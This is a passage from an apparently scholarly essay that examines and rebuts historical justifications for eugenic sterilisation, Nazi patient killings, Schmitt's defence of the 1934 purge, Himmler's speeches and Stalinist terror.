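Buck had lived since early childhood with foster parents named Dobbs. She told Lombardo in 1982 that Mrs Dobbs's nephew had raped her in the summer of 1923, while Mrs Dobbs was away. No court tested this account, but it would explain why the couple petitioned to commit her when she was seven months pregnant. The couple contradicted themselves in the petition and at the hearing about whether she was epileptic and when her symptoms had begun. The Colony's superintendent, Albert Priddy, treated the pregnancy as evidence that she was morally defective.

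Carrie Buck's school had promoted her as far as the sixth grade, and a year before she left, a teacher described her deportment and lessons as "very good." Seven of the eleven witnesses at the trial had either never met her or offered no opinion on her mental condition. Harry Laughlin, whose model law Virginia had partly copied, gave a scientific opinion without examining her and repeated descriptions of the family that Priddy had sent him. The evidence against her daughter Vivian was a Red Cross worker's remark that the baby, at seven months, was "not quite normal." Vivian later made her school's honour roll, and she died of an infectious disease at eight. Even Priddy had classed Carrie and her mother not as imbeciles but as "morons," a higher grade on the scale of the time.

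Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, could have found most of this, but he called no witnesses. He had sat on the Colony's board and approved sterilisations there before the law was passed. He was also a boyhood friend of Aubrey Strode, who had drafted the law and was now defending it. In December 1925 they appeared together before the board and reported that the case was in admirable shape to go to the highest court. Lombardo concludes that Whitehead meant to lose. Friendship alone would not show that, but it is hard to find an innocent reason for a lawyer to tell his client's opponents that their case was going well.

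After the decision, Whitehead asked the Court to rehear the case. He now argued that medical authorities disputed the benefits of sterilisation and that vaccination was nothing like permanent mutilation. These were the best arguments available, but the Court refused the request in October 1927. Priddy's successor, John Bell, sterilised Buck nine days later. She married twice, sang in a church choir and read a great deal. According to Georgia State University College of Law (2014), Lombardo was the last person to interview her before she died in 1983.

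These findings do not by themselves refute the case for sterilisation. A supporter could say that Virginia had chosen the wrong woman and should test people more carefully. Lombardo warns readers not to infer that the law would have been acceptable if Buck had fitted it. But Holmes had praised the law's "very careful provisions" against abuse, and Buck had a guardian, a lawyer, a hearing and two appeals, yet nobody brought out her school reports. Her guardian, Robert Shelton, went on serving as a paid guardian for other inmates for at least ten years, sometimes representing twenty-five at a single sitting.

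### The arithmetic of selection

Even if everything eugenicists said about heredity had been right and the courts had never made a mistake, one could still ask how quickly sterilisation would have worked.

Everyone carries two copies of most genes, one from each parent. Some conditions appear only in people who have two faulty copies, while people with one are healthy carriers. If q is the proportion of all copies in the population that are faulty, and people choose partners without regard to the gene, then the proportion of people with two faulty copies is q × q and the proportion of carriers is 2 × q × (1 − q). G. H. Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg published this rule separately in 1908. *Century of Hardy–Weinberg Equilibrium* compares it to Newton's first law of motion, because the proportions stay the same until something disturbs them.

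If one person in 100 has the condition, q is 1/10. Of the other 99, 18 are carriers and 81 have no faulty copy. If the state prevents every affected person from having children, the next generation comes from these 99, who have 198 copies of the gene, 18 of them faulty. q therefore falls only from 1/10 to 1/11. After n generations of this policy, q is q₀/(1 + n q₀), where q₀ is the starting value. Starting from 1/10, q is 1/(10 + n), and its square is the proportion of people affected.

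| Generations | q | People affected | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/10 | 1 in 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/11 | 1 in 121 | 25 |
| 10 | 1/20 | 1 in 400 | 250 |
| 22 | 1/32 | about 1 in 1,000 | 550 |
| 90 | 1/100 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,250 |

Progress is slow because sterilising affected people does not remove the faulty copies of the gene in healthy carriers, who have most of them. Carriers have 90% of the faulty copies at the start and 99% by the time only one person in 10,000 is affected.

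Reginald Punnett, a Cambridge geneticist, published this calculation in 1917. Five years earlier Charles Davenport, the leading American eugenicist, had predicted that keeping defective people from breeding for one generation would reduce their numbers "to practically nothing." Punnett's figures showed that such a reduction would take thousands of years.

Most conditions that do depend on a single gene are also much rarer than 1 in 100. For one that affects 1 person in 10,000, as phenylketonuria does in much of Europe, sterilising every affected person for a generation lowers the number of cases by about 2 per cent. Fraser Roberts and Slater (1948), in *Genetics, Medicine, And Practical Eugenics*, add that single genes very rarely cause the inherited differences among normal people.

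In 1917 the state could not have sterilised carriers as well, because nobody could identify them and there would have been too many. Penrose (1946), in his inaugural lecture at University College London, estimated that about two people in three carry at least one serious recessive defect. A principle that allows the state to sterilise anyone who might pass on a bad gene would therefore apply to most of the population.

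### The geneticists who did the sums and stayed

Ronald Fisher, a young statistician who later helped found modern genetics, replied to Punnett in 1924. He argued that the aim had never been to eliminate the last defective person, and that what mattered was how much a few generations could achieve. If the condition affects 1 person in 100, the number of cases falls by 17 per cent in the first generation. Fisher was right that this is a substantial fall, and it could be larger if carriers tend to marry one another.

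The reply assumes that feeble-mindedness is common and has a single recessive cause, and Penrose's survey later showed that the assumption of a single cause was wrong. The reply also looks weaker when the operations are counted. In a country of 40 million people, 400,000 would have the condition. Sterilising all of them would leave about 330,000 cases in the next generation, so the state would perform nearly six operations for each case it avoided.

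Paul, drawing on work with Hamish Spencer, shows that Fisher was typical. Edward East, the American geneticist who first pointed out what hidden carriers meant for eugenics, supported eugenics, as did Punnett. So did Heron, who had exposed the faulty family studies. Herbert Jennings, who did much to explain the arithmetic to the public, wrote that even if selection removed few of the defective genes, "every case saved is a gain." In the 1920s many people thought hidden carriers were a reason to expand eugenics, because there were more people to find.

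Jennings's remark shows why Punnett's calculation could not settle the debate over sterilisation. The calculation proves that sterilisation achieves little, but whether a little is enough depends on how much the operation harms the person sterilised. Someone who gives that harm no weight will accept any gain at all. A reader who rejects the policy because of Punnett's figures must already think that the harm to Carrie Buck matters.

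British geneticists ranged from Fisher, who supported eugenics throughout his career, to Penrose, who opposed it on scientific grounds (Fairbanks, Kiladi and Radick, 2026). J. B. S. Haldane was more cautious than hostile. In *Heredity and Politics* (1938), he warned that applying scanty knowledge too early would achieve little and discredit his science.

### The laws and why both left and right supported them

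*Buck v. Bell* gave other American legislatures a model they knew the Court would accept. Lombardo counts twenty states that passed sterilisation laws in the next ten years. Virginia sterilised more than 8,300 people between 1927 and 1972. The Teaching American History website's introduction to Holmes's opinion puts the national total at almost 70,000, a little above most estimates, with about 20,000 in California.

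The German government passed its Law for the Prevention of Hereditarily Diseased Offspring on 14 July 1933, less than six months after Hitler took office. The law listed nine conditions as grounds for sterilisation, including congenital feeble-mindedness, schizophrenia, hereditary deafness and severe alcoholism. Special courts, each with a judge and two doctors, decided the cases, and the police could bring people to the operation by force. Lombardo notes that the law shares much of its language with Virginia's, since both drew on Laughlin's model. He writes that Hitler sterilised millions, but historians now usually put the figure at about 400,000. Several thousand people died from the operations, and in 1939 the regime began to kill disabled patients.

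Sweden passed its first sterilisation law in 1934, under a Social Democratic government, and a broader one in 1941. By 1975 doctors had sterilised about 63,000 people, nearly as many as in the United States, which had about twenty times the population. More than nine in ten were women. Most had signed a form, and some wanted the operation, but officials could make sterilisation a condition of leaving an institution or having an abortion, so the number of truly voluntary cases is uncertain.

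Conservatives supported such laws because they worried about taxes, sexual morals and the growth of the poorer classes. Virginia passed its law after a budget crisis, when the governor had told the state hospitals to economise. Hospital managers hoped that sterilised patients could leave and earn their own living. Paul thinks the Depression had a similar effect elsewhere in the 1930s. She adds that many supporters did not care whether feeble-mindedness was hereditary, because they thought that such people made bad parents in any case.

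Progressives supported sterilisation because it resembled other reforms they were proud of. They wanted trained experts to manage public health, and they were used to hearing employers appeal to individual liberty when the state tried to limit working hours. When the Court struck down a New York law limiting bakers' hours in 1905, Holmes wrote a dissent that progressives admired. He argued that judges should leave such questions to legislatures, and he cited the vaccination case, as he later did in Buck's case. Louis Brandeis, the best-known progressive on the Court in 1927, joined Holmes's opinion in Buck's case, as did the conservative chief justice, William Howard Taft.

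This habit of mind made it easy to miss that New York's law protected bakers from more powerful employers, while Virginia's used the state's own power against some of its weakest people for the benefit of everyone else. A progressive could have trusted legislatures on wages and hours and still asked judges to protect people whom no legislator had to fear at an election.

Socialists had a further reason to support eugenics. A state that promises to feed, house and educate every child has an interest in how many children are born and who raises them. Alva and Gunnar Myrdal, who helped plan the Swedish welfare state, argued in 1934 for generous support for families and for sterilising people they thought unfit to raise children.

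### The critics and their grounds

The people who opposed sterilisation outright often had no training in genetics. G. K. Chesterton, the English Catholic novelist and journalist, published *Eugenics and Other Evils* in 1922, mostly from notes he had made before the First World War. He objected that "feeble-minded" was so vague that officials could apply it to almost anyone, and that nobody was fit to decide who should be born. He also thought that rich men were blaming poor people's heredity for the effects of low wages. He was careless about the science and often unfair to his opponents, but Carrie Buck's case supported his fear about how officials would use the term "feeble-minded".

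Pope Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilisation in the encyclical *Casti Connubii* on 31 December 1930. He allowed that doctors might advise some couples not to marry, but taught that rulers have no direct power over the bodies of their subjects and may not injure a person who has committed no crime, for eugenic or any other reasons. This rejects the public welfare premise of Holmes's argument, and the objection would hold even if all the claims about heredity were true. The condemnation had some effect. Catholics helped to defeat proposals in several countries, and Britain, where they campaigned alongside many in the Labour movement, never passed a sterilisation law. In Germany the cabinet approved its law six days before signing a treaty with the Vatican and waited until after the signing to publish it. A reader who did not share the pope's religion could ask why the state's power should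 stop at the body when it may already tax, jail and conscript. The best secular answer is that conscription and prison are themselves subject to conditions, such as an emergency or a fair trial for a crime, and Buck's case met neither.

Lancelot Hogben, a British zoologist, attacked the first premise in books published in 1931 and 1933. Eugenicists often stated how much of a trait was due to heredity and how much to environment. Hogben argued that there is often no fixed share, because a gene's effect may differ from one environment to another. In phenylketonuria, for example, the gene leads to severe disability on an ordinary diet but does little harm on a diet low in phenylalanine.

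In 1932 the American geneticist Hermann Muller told a eugenics congress in New York that eugenicists could not judge people's heredity in such an unequal society. A slum child and a banker's child grew up so differently, he argued, that comparing them revealed nothing about their genes. He also thought that a society devoted to profit would breed for the wrong qualities. But Muller supported eugenics himself. In 1935 he proposed using the sperm of outstanding men to father large numbers of children with women who volunteered, and he later recommended the idea in a letter to Stalin.

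Muller also wrote most of a statement that he and about twenty other geneticists published in September 1939, just after the Second World War began. An American news service had asked how to improve the world's population genetically in the most effective way. The signatories, who included Haldane and Hogben, replied that nobody could compare people's inborn worth until everyone had roughly equal opportunities. They rejected the idea that good genes belonged to particular classes or nations, and called for economic security, medical care and birth control. They still wanted people to guide human heredity deliberately, provided that participation was voluntary.

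In 1942 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let the state sterilise a man with three convictions for felonies such as stealing chickens, but not an embezzler who had taken the same amount. The justices objected to the unequal treatment but did not overrule *Buck v. Bell*. Virginia repealed its 1924 sterilisation law in 1974.

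## Nazi justifications from worthless life and national danger

In 1920, thirteen years before Germany passed its sterilisation law, Karl Binding and Alfred Hoche proposed legalising the killing of some patients. Binding had retired after forty years as a professor of law at Leipzig, and Hoche was professor of psychiatry at Freiburg. They did not get the idea from the Nazis, whose party took its name that year. The historian Paul Weindling writes that Hitler spoke only of "the weakest" and of "cretins," and that nationalist physicians and lawyers supplied the view of disabled people as a burden on society.

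### From permitted suicide to permitted killing

Binding and Hoche (1920), in *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Living*, divided the work between them. Binding made the legal case, roughly as follows:

1. Each person is sovereign over his own life, so the law does not forbid suicide.
2. The law already punishes killing less severely when the victim asked for it, and some older German codes were milder still if the victim was dying.
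3. Some lives have permanently lost all value, both for the person living them and for society.
4. So the law should let others end such lives, provided that nobody overrides a will to live.

Binding knew that little followed from the premise about suicide. In *Die Freigabe der Vernichtung lebensunwerten Lebens* (1922), he insists that the freedom to end a life belongs only to the person living it, and that a person's consent cannot make it lawful for someone else to kill him. He therefore needed another reason to permit killing other people.

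Binding thought the lighter sentences for killing at the victim's request were a first step toward recognizing in law that some lives are worth less. But a lighter sentence need not mean that. Courts are also lenient with a man who kills in sudden anger, and nobody infers from this that his victim's life was worth less. A better explanation, which Binding himself gives, is that someone who kills on request doesn't have to break the victim's will.

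Binding's most persuasive example is a patient dying in agony from cancer of the tongue, whose doctor gives a fatal injection of morphine. Binding argues that the doctor has only replaced a painful cause of death with a painless one. Many readers would agree with him, and several countries now let doctors help dying patients end their lives if they ask. Such patients belong to Binding's first group, the incurably ill or wounded who understand their condition and want to die. He then adds people with what he calls incurable idiocy, and people who have lost consciousness and would wake only to misery.

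Binding could not appeal to consent to justify killing people with severe intellectual disabilities, because they had not asked to die. He argued instead that they had neither a will to live nor a will to die, so killing them went against no one's will. The same argument would apply to newborn babies, who have no considered will to live either. A defender could reasonably answer that a healthy baby will develop one, but that answer gives up the idea that only a present will protects a life.

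Binding also says that these people would have consented if they had been able to understand their condition. This is a guess about what Binding himself would want if he were suddenly in their place. By the same reasoning, a concert pianist who would rather die than lose his hearing could consent to death on a deaf man's behalf.

He breaks his own rule here. Earlier he says that the law cannot permit a killing unless at least the person killed feels it as a release. He then says that people with incurable idiocy do not find their lives unbearable. If so, death would release them from nothing, and his rule forbids killing them. His remaining justification is the burden on other people, which he describes as terribly heavy.

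To make that burden vivid, he asks the reader to picture a battlefield covered with thousands of dead young men, and next to it an asylum where patients are carefully nursed. The contrast must have hurt readers in 1920, when Germany had just lost about 1.7 million soldiers. But the patients had not sent anyone to the front, and killing them would not bring a soldier back, so the contrast is at least as good an argument against the war as it is for killing the patients.

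The proposal also looked careful. A family member or guardian would have to apply to a panel of two doctors and a lawyer, whose decision had to be unanimous. A mother who still loved her child could object if she took on the care herself or paid for it. Nobody would have a duty to kill. But the panel could only check the diagnosis, because Binding had already decided that anyone with that diagnosis had a worthless life. He admitted that the panel would sometimes make mistakes, but answered that humanity loses so many members through error that one more or less hardly matters. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that these people were sovereign over their own lives.

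### From suffering to the cost of care

Hoche begins his half of the book by arguing that a doctor's duty to preserve life has never been absolute. Obstetricians sometimes kill a child during birth to save the mother, and surgeons know that some of their patients will die. But neither case is like killing a patient to save other people money, because the obstetrician is choosing between two lives, and the surgical patient or his representative, as Hoche himself notes, has agreed to the risk for the sake of a cure.

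He introduces the term "mental death" for the condition of people who, he says, cannot form clear ideas or feelings and are not aware of themselves. He argues that such a person cannot make any claim to life, so killing him violates no claim. But a person can have a claim without being able to make it. A baby who inherits a house cannot ask for it, but an uncle who sells it and keeps the money has still robbed him. Binding had relied on the same idea when he gave patients guardians.

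Hoche also says that pity for these patients is a mistake, because people who do not suffer cannot be pitied. This undermines Binding, who had said that only pity for the patient could justify killing. Hoche instead justifies it by the cost of keeping the patients in asylums.

Hoche wrote to the institutions and calculated that they spent an average of 1,300 marks a year on each patient. He estimated that there were 20,000 to 30,000 such patients, assumed they lived fifty years on average, and left the reader to imagine the "enormous capital" that Germany was losing. He did not calculate the total, which comes to between 26 and 39 million marks a year, or about half a mark for each person in Germany.

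He adds that the question had not been urgent while the country was prosperous. By that reasoning, a patient could have a right to live in 1913 and lose it in 1920 because the country had lost a war.

Hoche compares Germany to a difficult expedition with no room for people of half, a quarter or an eighth of normal strength. This reasoning would also condemn the soldiers who had come home without legs, but he says that Germany will always care for the physically disabled. He then mentions Adolphus Greely's polar expedition, in which Greely had a man shot for stealing food when the party was starving, and Robert Scott's, in which a man walked out into the snow to give the others a better chance. Unlike these men, the asylum patients had neither endangered their companions nor chosen to die.

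He also claims that a doctor can identify the "mentally dead" with complete certainty. In *The Nazi Doctors*, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton places the book in a German line of thought going back to Adolf Jost. Jost argued in 1895 that the state already sacrifices thousands of lives in war and may claim a similar power over the incurably ill. Hoche had rejected medical killing as recently as 1917, according to an extract from Lifton on PHDN, a website that collects documents on the Holocaust. He may have been rationalising Germany's defeat, or the war may really have changed his mind.

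The book met considerable opposition, and one of the clearest replies came from another psychiatrist, Oswald Bumke. At a conference in Munich in 1931, he asked his colleagues, "for God's sake," to leave the country's financial needs out of the matter, in a speech quoted by JewishGen, a Jewish genealogy organisation. He said that if cost were a reason to kill psychiatric patients, it would also be a reason to kill disabled veterans, widows whose children had grown up, and everyone living on a pension.

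### Meltzer's survey of parents

Ewald Meltzer, who ran a Protestant home for children with intellectual disabilities in Saxony, opposed the proposal. In the early 1920s he wrote to about 200 parents and guardians of the children in his care to ask whether they would consent to a painless shortening of the child's life if experts had established that the child's condition was incurable. He expected most of them to refuse. According to an article on NJN Network (2021), 119 said yes and 43 said no, so 73 per cent of those who answered would have consented.

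Meltzer published this survey in 1925, in a book against the killing. It is good evidence that many parents were desperate. They had placed their children in an institution, most had been through years of wartime hunger, and they were answering a hypothetical question on paper. It is much weaker evidence about whether the killing would be right, because the child's death would relieve the parents and nobody asked the children. The forty-three parents who refused would also have had to trust "experts" to respect their refusal.

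Some parents told Meltzer that they would rather not have been asked, and would have preferred to hear that the child had died of an illness. Meltzer opposed the killing of patients but reported these answers honestly. In 1939 Hitler's doctor, Theodor Morell, used the survey in notes on how to organise the killing, as an argument for deceiving families.

### The killing programme and von Galen's sermon

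The programme that began in 1939 dropped most of Binding's safeguards. Doctors in Berlin chose the victims from forms filled in by the asylums, usually without seeing the patients, and officials sent the families false causes of death. Howard Brody and M. Wayne Cooper rightly say in *Binding and Hoche's "Life Unworthy of Life"* that parts of the book contradict what the Nazis did. Binding would have had no grounds to excuse the killing of people who plainly wanted to live. But readers who accepted that some lives were worthless had lost their main reason to object when the state began deciding which ones.

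The SS newspaper *Das Schwarze Korps* had defended such killing in March 1937. Its writer said that the biblical phrase "Blessed are the poor in spirit" gives idiots no rights on earth, and added that nobody objects to their going to heaven. GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents, publishes a translation of this beside a letter that a patient named Helene wrote to her father from the Liebenau asylum on 1 October 1940, when she expected to die. The letter is clearly the work of a self-aware person. In the German text, *Zwei Sichtweisen auf die NS-„Euthanasie“*, she sends him a picture to remember her by, asks him to pray for her and to tell her brothers and sisters, and promises to remain steadfast.

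Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, attacked the killings on 3 August 1941 in a sermon that an English edition titles *The Third Sermon in Defiance of the Nazis*. He said that the patients were dying because some doctor or committee had classed them as unproductive, as if they were worn-out machines, lame horses or cows that no longer gave milk. The comparison fails because a patient does not exist to serve the nation in the way that a machine or an animal exists to serve its owner, who may destroy it when it stops being useful.

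He then argued that if the state may kill unproductive people, nobody will be safe once old and frail, and neither will soldiers who come home crippled. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, in *German bishop condemns the killing of people with disabilities*, quotes his warning that it would take only "some secret edict" to extend the method to others.

An official's reason for the killing, that the patients were unproductive, also covered a blinded soldier, even if he replied, as Hoche had done, that it would stop at the mentally dead. The forms from the asylums recorded what work each patient did. The programme had already killed some veterans of the First World War who were living in asylums. Because it was secret, nobody outside could have checked where it stopped.

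People printed and circulated thousands of copies of von Galen's sermon. Hitler wanted to avoid an open conflict with the Catholic Church, so he did not punish von Galen, but the regime persecuted some of the lower clergy who read the sermon from their own pulpits. On 24 August, three weeks after the sermon, Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing of patients.

The museum attributes the halt to such pressure. Some historians give the sermon less credit, because the organisers had already reached their original target of about 70,000 deaths. Both explanations may be partly right, since public unease had been growing for months and the programme's staff soon had other work.

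The organisers counted 70,273 deaths. They also calculated the food and money these deaths would save over ten years, and put the total at 885,439,800 marks. That is 1,260 marks a year for each person killed, close to Hoche's figure of 1,300, though the currency had changed in between. In 1990 researchers learned that nearly 30,000 of the victims' files had survived in the archives of the East German secret police (Hohendorf, Rotzoll and colleagues, 2002, *Victims of Nazi euthanasia, the so-called T4 action*).

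Doctors and nurses went on killing patients, including children, by other means. *The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust* (Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) gives a total of at least 230,000 deaths, while *The First into the Dark* (Robertson, Ley and Light) gives 300,000. The figures differ partly because historians count different hospitals in the occupied countries. Czech and colleagues add that staff from the programme moved to the camps in occupied Poland where the SS murdered 1.7 million Jews.

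Von Galen did not speak out from the pulpit in the same way for the Jews. His argument about old age and wounds worked because every listener could imagine being old or having a wounded son. Few Catholics in Münster could imagine the government one day classing them as Jews, so an appeal to their own safety would have moved them less.

### Schmitt on the killings of 30 June 1934

Binding and Hoche had argued that some people were useless. Other defenders of Nazi killing argued that the victims were dangerous. Carl Schmitt, one of the best-known constitutional lawyers in Germany, made an early argument of this kind in defence of the purge that began on 30 June 1934. Over three days Hitler had the leaders of the SA, his own party's street fighters, shot without trial, along with a number of conservatives. Hitler said that 77 people had died. Detlev Vagts (2012), in *Carl Schmitt's Ultimate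 Emergency*, writes that later research found two or three times as many, and he translates the article that Schmitt published on 1 August, "The Führer Protects Justice." Schmitt's argument is roughly this:

1. Germany collapsed in 1918 because its rulers were too attached to legal procedure to deal with traitors.
2. All law comes from a people's right to life, so the leader who protects that life is also the people's highest judge.
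3. In June 1934 the nation was in danger and Hitler acted as its judge.
4. So the killings did not need permission from the law, because they were themselves justice.

Schmitt supports the premise about 1918 by recalling that in October 1917 the government accused some socialist members of parliament of dealing with mutinous sailors, and parliament answered that there was no conclusive proof. He says the proof arrived a year later, with the revolution. But the revolution does not prove that those members had dealt with the sailors in 1917. Vagts also points out that the army had failed to defeat the Allies and that its own leaders had asked the government to make peace.

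Schmitt argues that a leader is a judge because anyone who separates the two roles makes the judge either the leader of the opposition or its tool. A judge who acquits a man for lack of evidence is neither. The argument also depends on the German word *Recht*, which means both law and justice. Hitler's orders may have become law in Germany in the sense that no court would challenge them, but it does not follow that they were just.

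Hans Kelsen, an Austrian constitutional lawyer, had answered a milder version of this argument in 1931. Schmitt had wanted the president to be the guardian of the constitution, and Kelsen objected that the president was one of the people most able to violate it, so he would be judging his own case. In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Kelsen from his chair at Cologne. Schmitt, who had just joined the faculty, was the only member who refused to sign a petition on Kelsen's behalf.

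Schmitt says that Hitler's action "was true judging" and rejects the excuse that he had acted illegally in an emergency. The law that Hitler's government passed on 3 July came close to that excuse by declaring the killings lawful as emergency defence of the state. By rejecting it, Schmitt avoids having to show that there was an emergency. Vagts thinks that Hitler probably believed in the threat, but says that nobody ever produced evidence of a plot. Some of the victims are also hard to connect with any danger. The SS shot General Kurt von Schleicher's wife along with him, and a few people died because their names resembled those of intended targets.

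Schmitt says that killings Hitler had not authorised were crimes and deserved severe punishment, but that courts may not decide which killings these were. By this reasoning, if a squad shot the wrong man, it was up to Hitler whether the killing was murder or an act of the highest justice.

Schmitt's argument would also have allowed his opponents to kill Hitler. If Schleicher, who was chancellor until January 1933, had decided that Hitler endangered the nation and had him shot, he could have claimed to be protecting the people's right to life. Schmitt might have replied that Schleicher was an official, not a true leader, but in the article he gives no way to recognise a true leader except that he has power and the people follow him, which can also be true of a murderer.

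Schmitt edited the journal that published the article, and Vagts notes that by August Schmitt had no reason to fear for his own life. Vagts adds that most Germans seem to have approved of the purge because they regarded the SA as thugs.

### The ethics taught to physicians

Nazi Germany taught medical students its own version of medical ethics. In *Lectures on Inhumanity* (2017), Florian Bruns and Tessa Chelouche found from course catalogues and archives that Germany made ethics lectures compulsory for medical students in 1939, the year the killing of patients began. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site that summarises their work, students were taught that human beings are of unequal worth, that preserving a pure Aryan people is a moral duty, that patients are obliged to stay healthy, and that public health comes before the care of the individual.

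Rudolf Ramm, a family doctor and committed Nazi, wrote the standard textbook, which sold out within a year. He claimed that Nazism had restored high professional standards, partly by removing Jewish doctors. The book included some ordinary rules, such as letting patients choose their doctor and not charging for unnecessary treatment, but these protected only patients whom the regime regarded as healthy members of the race. A Soviet court had Ramm shot in August 1945.

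The central premise, that the health of the people comes before the health of the individual, resembles the reasoning behind quarantine, which most doctors accept. But quarantine protects other people from catching a disease, and the quarantined person remains a patient whom somebody has to treat. Ramm's students learned to think of the people as a whole as the patient. If a doctor kills the two incurably ill residents of a village of 100, everyone left is healthy, but nobody's health has improved. A defender could say that the others will now have more food and nursing, but this repeats Hoche's argument about cost, which would also justify killing pensioners and wounded soldiers.

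The premise that people have unequal worth caused most of the harm, because those who accepted it had already decided whose health would count. The students got it from the race science and eugenics of the previous decades, and the evidence for these was as weak in Germany as elsewhere.

### Himmler at Posen

On 4 October 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, spoke for three hours to SS generals in Posen, in occupied Poland. A typescript and a sound recording survive. In the extract in Jewish Virtual Library's *The "Final Solution"*, Himmler says of the murder of the Jews, "We had the moral right, we had the duty towards our people." He justifies this by claiming that the Jews had wanted to destroy the Germans. He compares the murders with the purge of 30 June 1934, which he also describes as a hard duty that decent men carried out without talking about it.

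Germany could not claim self-defence against the Jews, because they were not attacking it. They had no army and no state, they had made up less than one per cent of the German population in 1933, and about 12,000 German Jews had died fighting for Germany in the First World War. Himmler came close to acknowledging this when he complained that every German knew one decent Jew and wanted to make an exception for him. These Germans knew more about the Jews they had met than about the ones they had only read about, but Himmler treated that knowledge as weakness.

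Two days later he told a meeting of party leaders why the SS also killed children. In the version quoted in *Himmler Speech*, he says he did not feel he had the right to kill the men and let their children grow up to take revenge on German sons and grandsons. He presents the murder of children as a duty of conscience. But the children would have had reason for revenge only because the SS had murdered their fathers. He would not have accepted the same argument from the Allies, whose bombers had killed many thousands of German parents by then.

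He also told the generals that SS men who took even a cigarette from the victims would die for it, because they had no right to enrich themselves. He was proud that the killing had done no harm to "our soul, our character."

### Whether this was a morality

Historians and philosophers disagree about how to interpret such language. Claudia Koonz argued in *The Nazi Conscience* (2003) that the Nazis had a moral outlook, in which people should sacrifice themselves for others but only fellow Germans counted. She thought teachers, professors and officials spread it more effectively than crude propaganda did. Wolfgang Bialas similarly described perpetrators with a clear conscience, who believed they were following a new racial ethics. Bruns and Chelouche's findings about the lectures support this view, and Czech and colleagues also say that Nazi Germany developed its own form of medical ethics.

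Herlinde Pauer-Studer and David Velleman studied Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who investigated theft and unauthorised murder in the concentration camps. Morgen helped to convict the commandant of Buchenwald, whom the SS executed in 1945, yet he worked within a system that was murdering millions with authorisation. Pauer-Studer and Velleman take his conscience seriously, but they think he applied familiar ideas such as honour and decency through a distorted picture of the society around him, so on their view the Nazis did not need a new morality.

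Critics reply that a code only looks like a morality if it gives its victims no reasons and its makers could not accept it in their victims' place. The philosopher Berel Lang argued in 1990 that the perpetrators knew they were doing wrong, citing how hard they worked to hide it. Secrecy is weak evidence on its own, because governments also hide things they think are right. But Himmler asked the party leaders never to speak of what he had told them, which suggests he expected many Germans to be horrified.

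On the other hand, the generals already knew about the murders, and many had taken part. If they had felt no need for moral reasons, Himmler could have just given them orders. But he may also have wanted to make sure that none of them could later claim ignorance, so the speech does not prove that they believed his reasons.

The disagreement is partly about the word "morality," but it also affects how anyone could have answered the Nazis. When they called their victims a threat, as Himmler called the Jews, the facts were a complete reply. He spoke differently about other peoples. In the Nuremberg translation, PHDN's *Partial Translation of Document 1919-PS* (1946), he spoke of Soviet prisoners as "raw material" and regretted their deaths only because Germany had lost their labour. He told the generals that if 10,000 Russian women collapsed while digging an anti-tank ditch, he cared only whether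 the ditch was finished. He did not call the women dangerous or say that their deaths were good for them, so there was no factual claim to correct.

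## Justifications of Stalinist terror from historical necessity

Stalin's prosecutors, like Himmler, claimed that their victims were dangerous. The philosophers and revolutionaries who defended communist terror relied more on the future. They reasoned roughly like this:

1. History is moving, by laws that Marxists can discover, towards a society without exploitation.
2. Only the Communist Party can bring that society about.
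3. It will be worth whatever it costs to reach.
4. So an act is right if it serves the Party's work and wrong if it hinders it.

The argument from historical necessity appealed to people who had seen the alternatives to Soviet communism, since governments that respected property and parliaments had sent about nine million soldiers to their deaths between 1914 and 1918.

The first premise fit the evidence poorly from the start, because Marxists had expected the revolution to begin in the advanced industrial countries, not in Russia. Leon Trotsky, who led the Red Army in the Russian civil war, admitted in 1920 that Russian workers had come first when they should have come last. Marxists could be wrong about the order and still be right about the direction of history, but the error left them no grounds for certainty. The first premise also conflicts with the conclusion, because nobody needs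 to kill to bring about a society that is inevitable. Dropping the claim of inevitability would mean giving up the promise that the new society will come.

The second premise treats the Party as if it were the working class. In the November 1917 election to the Constituent Assembly, the freest Russia had ever held, the Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the votes, and they dissolved the assembly after one sitting. Trotsky had warned in 1904 that under Lenin's plan the central committee would replace the party, and a dictator would replace the committee. In 1924, while losing to Stalin, he told a Party congress that nobody could be right against the Party, because history had provided no other way to be right.

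### What a certain future would justify

Suppose an official believes that he must kill ten million people to create a new society, and that this society will save one billion people from early death by war and hunger over the coming centuries. If he is certain, he expects a net gain of 990 million lives. Even if he had to kill 900 million, he would still expect a net gain of 100 million.

If he is not certain, he should multiply the billion by the chance that the killing adds:

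| Chance added by the killing | Expected lives saved | Lives taken | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 million | 10 million | +990 million |
| 10% | 100 million | 10 million | +90 million |
| 1% | 10 million | 10 million | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 10 million | −9 million |
| −5% | −50 million | 10 million | −60 million |

In the last row, the killing makes the new society less likely, perhaps because frightened officials lie about the harvest and the secret police end up in charge.

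A low probability of success does not by itself refute the argument. If the goal is to save a billion people, a 1 per cent chance is enough to offset ten million deaths, and a defender who thinks 1 per cent is too high can promise to save ten billion, which lowers the required chance to 0.1 per cent. But nobody in 1930 could tell whether terror raised the chance of success by 1 percentage point or lowered it by 5, whereas the deaths were certain. Treating success as certain hides this uncertainty, because an official who is sure of the outcome has no reason to check whether the policy is working.

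The same calculation could also have justified an anti-communist general in the civil war in killing ten million communists, if he had promised to save a billion people from communism. Many people would also object that killing innocent people to benefit others is wrong however likely the benefit, and the figures in the table don't address that objection.

### Lukács against Bolshevism and for it

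Georg Lukács, a Hungarian philosopher and critic, argued both sides within a few months. He published "Bolshevism as an Ethical Problem" in December 1918, the month he joined the Hungarian Communist Party. Monthly Review's *Lukács and the Tragedy of Revolution* (2022) quotes his objection to the "metaphysical assumption that good can issue from evil." He thought that democratic methods had a drawback too, since most people might not want the new world and a socialist would have to accept their decision. But in Daniel Bell's account in Partisan Review (1981), Lukács insisted that anyone who chose dictatorship must accept the new oppression as oppression. He could not share the Bolsheviks' faith that their class rule would end all class rule.

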